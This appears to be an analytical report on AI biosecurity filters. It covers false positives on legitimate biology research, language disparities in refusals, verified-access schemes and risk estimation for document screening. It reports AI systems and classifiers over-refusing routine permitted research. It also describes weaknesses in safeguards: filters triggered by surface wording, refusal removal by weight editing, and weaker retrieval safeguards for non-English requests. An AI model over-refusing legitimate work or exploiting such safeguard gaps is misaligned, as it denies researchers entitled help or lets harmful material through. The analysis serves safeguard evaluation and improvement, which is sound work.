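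Later versions of Fable kept the restrictions on professional biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, says the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but only for the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the biology safeguards as strong and directs biomedical research organisations to a verified access programme.

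### What a false flag costs the user

Ordinary users would still have received answers to some of the questions that Okonkwo and colleagues counted as refused. The researchers expected Opus 4.8 to answer the blocked questions, but the system reported Fable as the model in all 1,945 cases. This is probably because they used Anthropic's programming interface, where developers have to turn on fallback themselves, according to Anthropic. In the consumer apps, fallback is on by default.

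With fallback to Opus 4.8, the loss on examination questions is small. Fable answered 65.0% of all PubMedQA questions correctly when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 scored 75.2% on the whole set, and if it did equally well on the questions Fable refused, the combined score would be about 80%. The same calculation raises the MedQA score from 79.7% to about 96%. The loss is probably larger in research, where the stronger model has a greater advantage. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards, to those from Opus models about 80% of the time.

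A false flag on a retrieved page can also affect unrelated work in the same conversation. If one of forty abstracts in a literature review triggers a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the rest of the review could run on Opus, the weaker model, because the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. After the switch, the flagged abstract may cause another block if it is still in the conversation.

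Users may also pay for false positives. Anthropic bills for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any output, and charges separately for the Opus answer. It says that billing for blocked requests helps to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request containing 100,000 tokens of retrieved papers would cost $1.

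### Short questions and laboratory work

Models from other developers rarely refuse simple questions about biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by biologists with doctorates. Of these, 144 were harmless prompts that a model should always answer, ranging from routine molecular biology to general questions about pathogens, biosafety and bioweapons. Most models answered more than 98% of these harmless prompts. The lowest scores were 76.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 78.7% for Claude Opus 4.7.

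The prompts that these two models wrongly refused were mostly about subjects close to dangerous ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes these errors as misjudgments of borderline prompts rather than blanket refusals, and says over-refusal is a problem in a minority of models. This is reassuring for a student asking about cell division, but toxicologists work on borderline subjects every day, so the error rate on those subjects matters more to them than the average.

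The benchmark also provides evidence that a developer can restrict more hazardous material without blocking more harmless questions. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again in July. The share of hazardous prompts it refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless prompts changed by at most about two percentage points. Two of the other three models they retested refused substantially fewer hazardous prompts than they had before. These changes show that an error rate for a commercial filter can go out of date within weeks.

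Refusals are far more common when an agent has to carry out research. Wintermute and colleagues assembled 61 routine tasks based on published studies, most with data files attached, and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Wintermute's co-author Patrick Boyle said of using frontier AI for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration."

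GPT-5.5's false positive rate depends heavily on the material. The model answered at least about 98% of the harmless BioTIER prompts. In the agent test, however, the provider's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%, for a total of about 44%. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual, whereas the agent tasks involve practical work on sequences, structures and protocols. The methods section of a scientific paper more closely resembles the agent tasks.

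Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that both kinds of refusal depend on surface wording. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because it would also appear if some filters were stricter than others. They also found that the excess of routine refusals grew with the biosafety level of the work, from level 1 to level 3. This fits their explanation better, since work at higher levels involves more dangerous organisms and probably more alarming names.

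The test's design also contributes to the result, because the routine tasks often contain alarming terms and the experts wrote the hazardous ones to avoid them. The gap shows that filters can block routine tasks and pass hazardous ones, but it does not measure how often they would do so in a typical week in a laboratory. Wintermute and colleagues caution that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a developer with a strict policy might refuse some of them on purpose.

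### Open classifiers on research data

Commercial refusals combine the effects of several safeguards, so it is hard to tell what a classifier would do on its own. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists and helped create the agent benchmark, tested classifiers alone in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. Its staff pasted the contents of the data files into the text of 40 of the routine tasks and 33 of the hazardous ones, then gave the result to six open classifiers. Of the tests, this is the closest to screening a supplementary file, because the classifiers judged scientific data as well as a request.

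| Classifier | Routine tasks flagged | Hazardous tasks flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 28% | 24% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting tested | more than 50% | 24% |
| Nemotron | 12% | 9% |

A classifier that flagged tasks at random would flag the same share of both groups. Only Llama Guard 4 did clearly better than chance, and it flagged 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks. Two classifiers that are not in the table, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, flagged 14 and 11 of the routine tasks. With so few tasks the rates are rough, and Llama Guard 4's true rate could be between about 40% and 69%.

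Changing the threshold could not have fixed Shieldstral, a classifier from the French company Mistral. Its AUROC was 0.41, which means a randomly chosen routine task had a higher danger score than a randomly chosen hazardous one 59% of the time.

The classifiers flagged tasks with familiar disease names most often. Five of the six classifiers flagged a *Salmonella* genetics toolkit, a malaria gene drive (an inherited genetic change that spreads through mosquitoes), a mouse model of multiple sclerosis and a study of a meningitis virus. Four flagged an Ebola diagnostic test. LatchBio suggests that the classifiers learned to associate these names with danger from their training data. The stated reasons were often plainly wrong. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria project as sexual content, and Llama Guard 4 labelled the Ebola test as abuse of a code interpreter. Llama Guard applied its weapons category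 34 times to routine work and three times to the hazardous tasks.

WildGuard sometimes responded to long stretches of genetic sequence with repeated phrases or invented sequences instead of a verdict. A filter that covers sequence files needs a rule for handling missing verdicts, just as it needs one for formats it cannot read.

Most of these classifiers target general harms such as violence and abuse, so biology data is far from what they were designed to screen. The results are evidence against using an open classifier for this purpose without further training, rather than against document screening altogether. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than random flagging even when LatchBio included a biosecurity policy in their instructions.

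### Compounds and actions in chemistry

*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to the same weakness in chemistry. It compared how three open classifiers treated requests about 13 risky compounds and 13 control compounds. Llama Guard admitted 74.0% of the requests about risky compounds but only 65.9% of those about controls, so it blocked a larger share of the requests it should have allowed. GPT-OSS Safeguard admitted 90.9% and 92.8% respectively, and Nemotron admitted 99.0% of both. With only 13 compounds in each group, Llama Guard's eight-point difference could be due to chance. Still, there was no sign that Llama Guard, which blocked more requests than the other two classifiers, was better at telling risky compounds from controls.

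Shao and colleagues then built a system that assesses the compound and the requested action separately. It checks the compound against official registries and compares its structure and predicted effects with those of known hazards. A small language model classifies the request as describing, protecting, making or acquiring. The system allows questions about a flagged compound's properties or safe handling but blocks requests to make or obtain it.

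The system allowed 98.3% of the descriptive and protective requests. All 269 that it wrongly restricted came from two request templates, one about approval forms for acquiring samples and one about editing an existing text. Both templates contained terms for laboratory operations but no request for help with those operations. The error rate is probably higher on unfamiliar wording, because the developers had examined the test wording while building the system.

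The system also withheld 25.1% of requests to make or acquire control compounds. In about five sixths of those cases, it found no sign of danger but could not confirm the compound's identity or source, so it held the request for review. Better records would remove many of these delays without changing the threshold. Covering more languages could add to the delays, because a compound's name in another language may not match the registry even when the substance is well known.

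### From requests to documents

Document filters will probably also react to names, and may do so more strongly than request filters, because a paper may repeat "Ebola" in its title, abstract, tables and references, and so in several windows, whereas a request mentions it once or twice. A developer can test for this by adding a few sentences about a feared disease to papers on unrelated subjects, such as crop yields or bridge design, and checking whether the scores jump.

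The percentages do not carry over directly, because these benchmarks, like the one used for HaloGuard, contain many hard cases. A rough estimate for a particular group of users has to take account of how much of their reading is near the boundary. If a share *s* of their documents is close to a dangerous subject, with a false positive rate of *f*₁, and the rest have a rate of *f*₂, then

overall false positive rate = *s* × *f*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *f*₂

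Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 28% of legitimate documents near the boundary (*f*₁), the same as the share of routine tasks that WildGuard flagged, and 0.05% of other legitimate documents (*f*₂). If 0.5% of the documents in general traffic are near the boundary, the overall false positive rate is about 0.2%. For a virologist, if 60% of the documents they read are near the boundary, the rate is about 17%, or nearly seven false flags in a task with 40 documents. A developer who monitored only the average for general traffic would see little sign of this problem.

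ChemGuard-MS's separation of compound and action is harder to apply to documents than to user requests. A user asks for one thing at a time, but a single paper may describe a substance, explain how to make it and warn about its dangers. Its methods section is written as a procedure whatever the purpose of the research. A filter could judge each passage separately and withhold only the detailed procedure, leaving the abstract and results. The paper would keep much of its value for a literature review, but not for a scientist who needs to check or repeat the method.

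False positives on documents can also be harder for users to notice than false positives on questions. Someone whose question triggers a refusal or a fallback usually receives a message about it. If a filter silently removes a paper, the assistant may write a fluent summary of the remaining ones, and the reader has no reason to suspect a gap. Suppose a review of a vaccine should include 50 studies and the filter removes the 10 that used live virus. The summary would be missing a fifth of the evidence, all from one kind of experiment, and its conclusion could be wrong. A notice listing the title and address of each withheld document would let the researcher find those papers another way.

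## Effects on researchers outside English-speaking settings

A researcher who works partly in Portuguese or Thai may face more false flags than a colleague who reads only English, and may have fewer ways to get back what a filter withholds. These disadvantages multiply. If a task uses *n* harmless documents, the filter's false positive rate is *f*, and the researcher recovers a share *a* of the withheld documents, for example through verified access or an appeal, then

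documents lost per task = *n* × *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose a filter wrongly withholds 1% of English papers and 3% of papers in another language. A researcher who retrieves 40 English papers per task and recovers half of those withheld loses an average of 0.2 papers per task. A researcher who retrieves 24 English papers and 16 in the other language, and recovers only a tenth of those withheld, loses about 0.65, more than three times as many. Either the higher error rate or the lower recovery rate alone would have less than doubled the loss.

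These numbers are invented, and the evidence for each link in the chain is uneven.

| Link | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| More non-English sources | Languages of conservation research | Languages of the documents that assistants retrieve |
| More false flags on them | User prompts in some languages, such as Hindi and Thai | Scientific papers |
| More work to replace a lost source | Time that environmental scientists spend reading English | Time lost because of filters |
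| Fewer ways to appeal | Nothing beyond published terms and users' complaints | Any difference between countries or languages |
| Less verified access | Nothing beyond eligibility rules | Acceptance rates by country |

### Non-English science and its readers

Tatsuya Amano and colleagues searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for research on biodiversity conservation published in 2014. In *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (2016), they report that 35.6% of the 75,513 documents they found were not in English. Conservation has many local subjects and readers, so the share is probably lower in molecular biology. It could be just as high for reports on crop diseases or pesticide poisoning, which a hazard filter is more likely to flag.

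Some non-English research covers places and species that English papers miss. *Tapping into Non-English-Language Science for the Conservation of Global Biodiversity* (Amano et al., 2021) found 1,234 non-English studies that tested conservation measures. Adding them to the English studies expanded the geographical coverage of the evidence by 12% to 25% and the number of species covered by 5% to 32%, although the non-English studies tended to have weaker designs.

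A filter that works badly in Japanese also affects people who cannot read Japanese. If it withholds a Japanese paper, a Japanese scientist can still open the page and read it, but an English-speaking scientist who relied on the assistant to translate the paper cannot. The researchers who wrote the paper then lose a reader.

For *The Manifold Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Science* (2023), Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists in eight countries. Early in their careers, non-native speakers needed up to 91% more time than native speakers to read a paper in English and up to 51% more time to write one. They also reported more rejections because of their English. These findings rely on the scientists' own estimates and cover only the environmental sciences.

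If a filter withholds ten English papers that would take a native speaker an hour each to read, a non-native speaker could need 19 hours to read them without the assistant. So even if the filter had the same error rate in every language, some non-native speakers would spend nearly twice as long reading the withheld papers as native speakers.

### How safety training affects harmless questions

Developers also train the assistant's own model to refuse dangerous requests, and this training may disadvantage users of some languages more than others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with versions altered to remove their refusals. The method finds a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing, then changes the weights so the model can no longer use it. The comparison concerns model training, not filters.

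Both versions of each model answered the same 300 harmless prompts, which came from three benchmarks designed to provoke mistaken refusals. One benchmark includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Yoon and colleagues used the English prompts and machine translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer was more helpful, twice for each pair with the order reversed. Their measure for a language *L* is

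Safety Cost(*L*) = probability that the judge prefers the answer from the version without refusals

The gap for a language is its Safety Cost minus the Safety Cost for English. The table averages the results for the five other languages. The last two columns show the share of the hardest benchmark's prompts that the safety-trained model refused.

| Model | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, other languages | Refused, English | Refused, other languages |
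|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | 12% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | 17% | 14% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users consistently bear a higher Safety Cost, but only Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 clearly show this pattern. Llama 3.3 had almost no average gap, and its Safety Cost was lower in Chinese and Thai than in English. For Qwen3, English speakers had the highest cost. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher cost for non-English users to safety training that fails to take effect in other languages. Their results on harmful prompts give this explanation only limited support, because Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of them in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages. Qwen3's refusal rates also come from its reasoning mode, while its Safety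 Cost comes from its ordinary mode.

A Safety Cost of 50% means the judge favoured neither version overall. Gemma 3's figures are well below that, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version, even outside English. Removing the refusals probably damaged the model, since its average score on ordinary ability tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2. The gap between English and other languages therefore means that the safety-trained version had a smaller lead in other languages, which is weaker evidence of harm than the name "Safety Cost" suggests.

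Two checks nevertheless suggest that much of the gap is real. On 300 ordinary prompts that should not trigger safety behaviour, the gap fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma 3 and from 10.9 to about zero for Qwen2.5. Yoon and colleagues also repeated the main comparison using only pairs of similar length, in case the judge had scored longer answers higher, and about 70% of the gap remained in both models.

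The refusal rates are easier to interpret and closer to a filter's false positive rate. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 refused about twice as many of the hardest harmless prompts in the other languages as in English. The amount of training text in a language was a poor predictor of the refusal rate. In additional tests, Llama 3.3 refused 33% of these prompts in French but only 7% in Thai.

On the two easier benchmarks, refusals explained little of the gap. The judge more often preferred an answer because it was more practical or covered more ground, and that difference would not show up in a count of refusals. This could add to the effect of a filter that silently withholds sources. For instance, the filter might remove a Thai paper, and the model might then give a thinner answer about the remaining ones.

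### A Lassa fever vaccine project in Nigeria

Local diseases can increase the burden on researchers whatever language they use. Nigeria's federal government called on scientists to develop vaccines after a resurgence of Lassa fever, a viral disease endemic there. One scientist, whose laboratory designs vaccines using bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), described asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help. The scientist wanted to choose representative sequences based on the genetic diversity of local strains, then identify epitopes, the parts of a virus that the immune system recognises.

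ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of a scientist's request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek engaged with the question and helped design the epitopes, which the scientist now plans to display on a phage for testing. The scientist supports biological safeguards but asks what a refusal achieves if it only sends the user to another system.

This account is not evidence of a language effect. English is Nigeria's official language, and the scientist does not report trying the same request in Hausa or Yoruba, or comparing results with a laboratory in the United States. It is also unclear from the account whether a filter or the model's own training caused the restrictions, or whether a retrieved document was involved.

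The subject is a more likely explanation. Laboratories handle Lassa virus at the highest biosafety level, so a filter might flag work on it anywhere, but countries where such diseases are endemic have more reason to study them. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 28% of harmless documents close to a dangerous subject and 0.05% of others, as in the virologist's example. If 5% of a public health team's reading is close to such a subject, its overall false positive rate would be about 1.4%. If an outbreak raised that share to 30%, the rate would be about 8.4%. Researchers' location can therefore affect how often they are wrongly flagged, even if the filter is equally accurate in every language.

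### Who can get verified access

A verified access programme could help such researchers by giving them looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers this only to organisations. The organisation must prove its identity, show that the person applying is authorised to do so, and describe research that fits its mission. The terms also cover misconduct policies, controls against insider misuse, and a named person responsible for monitoring access. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

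Anthropic says its equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life science professionals access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted life scientists can use that model. By default, the company retains data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could be an obstacle for a hospital with strict rules on patient records.

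Other schemes lower the price or offer a specialised model.

| Scheme | Who can apply | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind preview | Eligible institutions | A specialised life sciences model |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program | Researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organisations | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work |
| Anthropic's Team plan for scientists | Principal investigators at universities and nonprofit institutes | Free or discounted subscriptions |
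| Anthropic's AI for Science | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in credits per project |

A subscription or a grant of credits doesn't by itself loosen any safeguards, so a laboratory with free access to Claude could still be unable to use the strongest Claude model for virology.

### Countries and nationality

OpenAI's terms for its biology programme don't specify which countries are eligible. The user csernab, in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, had the impression that the programme was available only in the United States or was hard for individuals to access. The terms support only the claim about individuals. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* is open to academic and nonprofit institutions worldwide.

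Nationality has limited access to AI in other cases. VOI's *Anthropic Launches AI For Science Program* reports that, at its launch, the credits scheme excluded citizens of several countries, including Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-June the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable about two weeks later, but restored Mythos first for a set of US organisations. A scientist in Brazil could lose access without any change in their work or credentials.

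Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company developed its biology access programme with the US government. The partnership may help with security checks but could make foreign universities wary of depending on the programme.

### Students, small laboratories and appeals

The clearest barrier is that an institution has to apply for access. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan writes that their university has no institutional account and no budget for one. The automated help service kept repeating the same instructions to set up a workspace and apply. The barrier can also affect researchers in English-speaking countries, as a doctoral student in the United States complains in the same thread that individuals cannot apply. People with bad experiences are more likely to post, so the thread is not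 evidence of how common these problems are.

Poorer universities probably find the requirements harder to meet. A three-person laboratory can hardly separate duties or appoint someone to monitor insider threats, so it would do better to apply through its university, which may already have a biosafety committee and a research integrity office. Applying in English also takes longer for researchers who are less fluent in it. There seem to be no public figures on acceptance rates by country, so this is all inference.

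Students can ask a supervisor or department to apply, and OpenAI's approved uses include scientific education under institutional supervision. OpenAI's discounted plan is less suitable for beginners, because *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires a publication in the past three years. Anthropic's plan for scientists has a one-seat minimum and lets a verified principal investigator add other lab members. A Lassa vaccine project appears to fit OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which covers medical countermeasures.

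OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, and its biology terms set out no appeal process. Anthropic's rules for its credits scheme make judging decisions "final and binding", but these decisions concern funding, not blocked content. In describing its earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions, OpenAI acknowledges that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

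Looser safeguards for verified users can also hide a filter's weakness in a language. If a large Brazilian institute is verified and its staff stop receiving false flags on Portuguese papers, the developer hears fewer complaints from the people best placed to explain the errors, even though unverified researchers still receive the flags.

### Why equal error rates are usually impossible

A developer might promise the same false positive rate and the same recall in every language. This is usually impossible if the filter separates harmless from hazardous text less well in one of them. Assume again that harmless and hazardous scores follow bell curves of equal width. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Then

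*z*(recall) − *z*(false positive rate) = *d*

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A threshold changes both rates but leaves *d* unchanged. Two languages with the same recall and the same false positive rate must therefore have the same *d*.

Suppose *d* is 4 in English and 2.5 in another language. The table shows the results for 100,000 documents in each language, 100 of them hazardous.

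| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Harmless documents flagged | Hazardous documents passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 1% | 95% | 999 | 5 |
| Other language, equal false positive rate | 1% | 57% | 999 | 43 |
| Other language, equal recall | 20% | 95% | about 20,400 | 5 |
| Other language, compromise | 5% | 80% | 4,995 | 20 |

AUROC could make this difference look minor, because scores of 0.998 in English and 0.961 in the other language would both sound excellent.

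There are exceptions, such as a filter that separates the two groups perfectly in both languages and so has no errors to distribute. Real scores that don't follow bell curves may also happen to give equal error rates at one pair of thresholds. A developer can also equalise the error rates by making the better filter worse. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed that adding randomness to decisions can make both kinds of error rate equal, a standard they called equalised odds. In the example, the developer could ignore about 40% of English flags at random and add a few random ones. Both languages would then have a recall of about 57%, but this wouldn't help people who read harmless papers in the other language.

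### The case for each standard

Equal false positive rates across languages give researchers the same access to legitimate science. Most people never retrieve a hazardous document, so nearly every flag they see is false. If the filter had equal recall across languages instead, a researcher using 40 harmless papers in the language it handles less well would lose access to eight of them on average. Equal false positive rates are also easier to verify, because a university can test them using only harmless papers.

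The objection to this standard is that someone who wants dangerous material could search in the language where the filter is weaker and have the assistant translate the results. Equal recall across languages closes that gap, so it is the more defensible standard when a single missed document could contribute to mass casualties.

Supporters of equal recall can also argue that weak coverage leaves the language's own speakers less protected. Yoon and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers to 16.2% of harmful prompts in Vietnamese and 7.9% in English, which is some evidence that model training protects speakers unequally. The argument is persuasive for fraud or encouragement of self-harm, where the victim is often the person reading the text. It is weaker for a retrieval hazard filter, because a Vietnamese protocol for a transmissible virus endangers people everywhere, although instructions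 for making a poison from locally sold chemicals might mainly endanger people nearby. Equal recall can also harm the same community if the filter withholds public health guidance along with the hazardous documents.

A developer who compromises can leave one group worse off on both measures, as in the last row of the table. Yoon and colleagues call this a double penalty and say it affects most non-English languages in their study. Their figures show it in only nine of 20 combinations of model and language. Even that count depends on their measure of protection, the drop in unsafe answers from a model's version without refusals to its safety-trained version. By this measure, Thai speakers using Qwen2.5 are less protected than English speakers, although the safety-trained model gave unsafe answers 3.2% of the time in Thai and 6.7% in English.

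Developers can apply different standards to different kinds of content. Explicit instructions for building a weapon have almost no legitimate readers and resemble few ordinary papers, so a developer can aim for equal recall across languages there with fairly few false flags. Dual-use papers have many legitimate readers and are harder to distinguish from harmless ones, so an equal false positive rate is the better standard for them. This requires a filter that can tell the two kinds of content apart in the weaker language. If it can't, no threshold will make the filter fair on both measures.

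## Estimating how much risk extra coverage removes

Covering another language or file format stops a hazardous document only if several conditions hold. An assistant has to retrieve such a document in that language or format, the model has to be able to use it, and the filter has to catch it. The benefit also depends on whether another copy would have reached the model anyway, and on whether later safeguards would have blocked the answer. A developer can estimate the benefit as a product:

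documents stopped only by the new coverage = *h* × *u* × *m* × *r* × *g*

Here *h* is the number of hazardous documents retrieved per year, *u* the share for which no other copy would get through, *m* the share the model can use, *r* the filter's recall, and *g* the share that later safeguards would miss. Each share applies only to documents that meet the earlier conditions.

The table gives invented ranges for a language in which an assistant retrieves 20 million documents a year.

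| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous documents retrieved (*h*) | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| No other copy gets through (*u*) | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Model can use them (*m*) | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Filter catches them (*r*) | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Later safeguards would miss them (*g*) | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Stopped only by the new coverage | 0.02 | 48 | 2,400 |

The result could be anywhere from one document in 50 years to almost one a week. Better estimates of *h*, *u* and *g* would narrow that range far more than a better estimate of *m*.

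Most people who retrieve dual-use papers have legitimate reasons, so the number of documents a filter stops doesn't measure how much risk it removes. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a way to estimate that risk. Their "uplift model" combines how likely a novice is to cause large-scale harm after a given amount of work with how much time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the chance of success for a given amount of time because evading them takes time. The developer estimates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. To assess wider coverage, a developer could run the model with the current filter and with the wider one. The method is a proposal built around a hypothetical company, and it relies heavily on expert judgment about how many people would try to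 cause harm and how long they would persist.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks down the risk of cyberattacks in a similar way. It starts with the risk without AI, then estimates how much of the increase each factor accounts for.

### Bounding the factors with harmless documents

A developer can bound *h* and *r* together by running a trial version of the filter in the new language without blocking anything. Suppose it flags 10,000 of the 20 million documents the assistant retrieves in a year. A specialist checks a random 300 of the flagged documents inside the developer's system, records only a verdict on each, and finds none hazardous. By the 3/*n* rule, probably fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, which means the filter flagged fewer than 100 hazardous documents. If its recall is at least 25%, the assistant retrieved fewer than 400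 hazardous documents.

The number of correct flags is *h* × *r*, so the developer can estimate the benefit without knowing the recall separately. The high values of *h* and *r* in the table would mean 200 correct flags, but the limit from the trial is 100. Using that limit cuts the top estimate from 48 documents to 24. Checking a random sample of all retrieved documents would be far less efficient, because the specialist would have to read 150,000 documents and find nothing hazardous to rule out a base rate above 20 per million.

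Other copies of the same material affect *u* differently depending on whether the filter already covers them. Suppose a hazardous method appears in both a Korean thesis and an English paper, and the filter catches 90% of such papers in English. Nine times out of ten, covering Korean then removes the only version that would have reached the model. If there are three English copies and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all three is still 73%. But if the other copy is in a language the filter doesn't cover, the method can still reach the model even if the filter adds Korean.

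Harmless questions can show how much sources overlap. Specialists could write questions about obscure but safe findings in Korean papers, much as SecureBio did when it tested ChatGPT agent, and run the assistant with and without Korean documents. Suppose it answers 80 questions with the Korean documents. Without them, it answers 62 of the 80 from English sources and 8 from other uncovered sources, and fails on 10. If the material had been hazardous, the English filter would have blocked about 56 of the 62 English answers. Covering Korean would then have stopped the assistant from answering about 66 of the 80 questions (the 56 plus the 10 failures), or 82%. But it wouldn't stop a person who can find and read the English papers without the assistant. If everyone could do that, only the 10 failures would count, or about 12%. The size of *u* therefore depends largely on how much the assistant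 adds to what someone could do alone.

To estimate *g*, a developer has to know how well the later safeguards perform on the documents that the new filter catches. The UK AI Security Institute notes that testing all safeguards together is often impractical, and describes testing them separately and combining the results. Multiplying the separate results can overstate the benefit, because plainly worded hazards are easy for every filter to catch. If the answer filter misses 20% of hazardous material overall but only 5% of what the document filter catches, the true benefit is a quarter of the estimate from multiplication. The developer can check whether the filters catch the same documents by training both to detect a harmless stand-in topic, such as detailed brewing procedures, and running them on the same set of documents.

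### The language of the request and the language of the page

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, National University of Singapore, October 2026) is relevant to *m*. The researchers tested ten models in seven languages on 296 harmful behaviours, each paired with a web page that directly assisted it. The user's message included the page's address, and the model decided whether to retrieve the page before answering the request. The researchers varied the languages of the request, the page and the answer separately. Unlike most results on filters, the study covers retrieved pages, but it examines how models respond to them and does not test a page filter.

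Translating only the page produced no consistent rise in harmful answers in the eight models run under comparable settings. In four closed models, the average share of harmful answers after retrieval was 46.5% with English pages and 43.4% with translated ones. In four small open models, the shares were 64.3% and 63.4%.

The language of the request mattered much more. On average, the ten models agreed to retrieve the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages. For the 42 chemical and biological behaviours, the rate was 27.9% in English and ranged from 32.1% to 58.3% in the others. The closed models accepted about 95% of harmless requests in each language tested, so a general rise in retrieval does not explain the difference. The gap between the acceptance rates for harmless and harmful requests shrank from 56.5 percentage points in English to 22.0 in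 the most affected language.

The result for translated pages has two possible explanations. Models may use foreign-language pages as easily as English ones, in which case *m* is close to 100% and an English-only filter leaves a real gap. Or models may already be able to give a harmful answer without the page, in which case the page adds little risk in any language and filtering it would remove little.

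Some evidence suggests that the models relied on information from their training. When Nawal and colleagues asked the small models to restate harmful requests in the language they understood least, the models identified the goal only 10% of the time. Yet when the requests were in English and the pages were in that language, 61.7% of the models' answers were harmful, nearly as many as with English pages. The models are very unlikely to have taken much technical detail from pages they understood so poorly.

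An earlier study by the same group, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used English pages and scored the answers of eight open models from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance.

| Page given to the model | Average harmfulness |
|---|---:|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off-topic page | 1.72 |
| On-topic page arguing against the behaviour | 2.25 |
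| On-topic page directly assisting it | 2.91 |

Even pages that argued against the behaviour made answers more harmful, often with details that were not on the page. The researchers suggest that a relevant page activates knowledge the model already has. If so, replacing every assisting page with a warning would lower average harmfulness from 2.91 to 2.25, and about 40% of the increase over having no page would remain. This estimate is rough because the pages differed in length and authority as well as stance. The effect of opposing pages was also much smaller in some closed models.

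These results probably apply least to the material a retrieval hazard filter is mainly for. The 296 behaviours tested were general harms, and 80 of them concerned copyright. A model is more likely to need a retrieved page for a specialised laboratory method, especially if its developer removed such material from the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*. The foreign-language pages were also translations of English web pages, so the study could not test material that exists only in another language, or in a scan or spreadsheet. Most of the models were old by late 2026. The closed ones were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

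A developer could measure *m* for current models by asking harmless questions that a model cannot answer without a particular document, then supplying that document in different languages and formats. File formats may make more difference than languages, since a model that reads Japanese well may still misread a faint Japanese table.

### Better request screening or wider page screening

The Singapore results are a good reason to improve request screening first when protection against plainly harmful requests is weaker in a language. Screening requests also takes much less compute than screening papers, because requests are far shorter.

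One option is to translate requests into English before the model decides whether to retrieve. Nawal and colleagues tried this with the four closed models in four languages. Before translation, the models' retrieval rates for harmful requests ranged from about 43% to 73%. After translation, they ranged from 42% to 50%, compared with 39% for requests originally in English. Translation removed most, but not all, of the excess in the worst-affected language.

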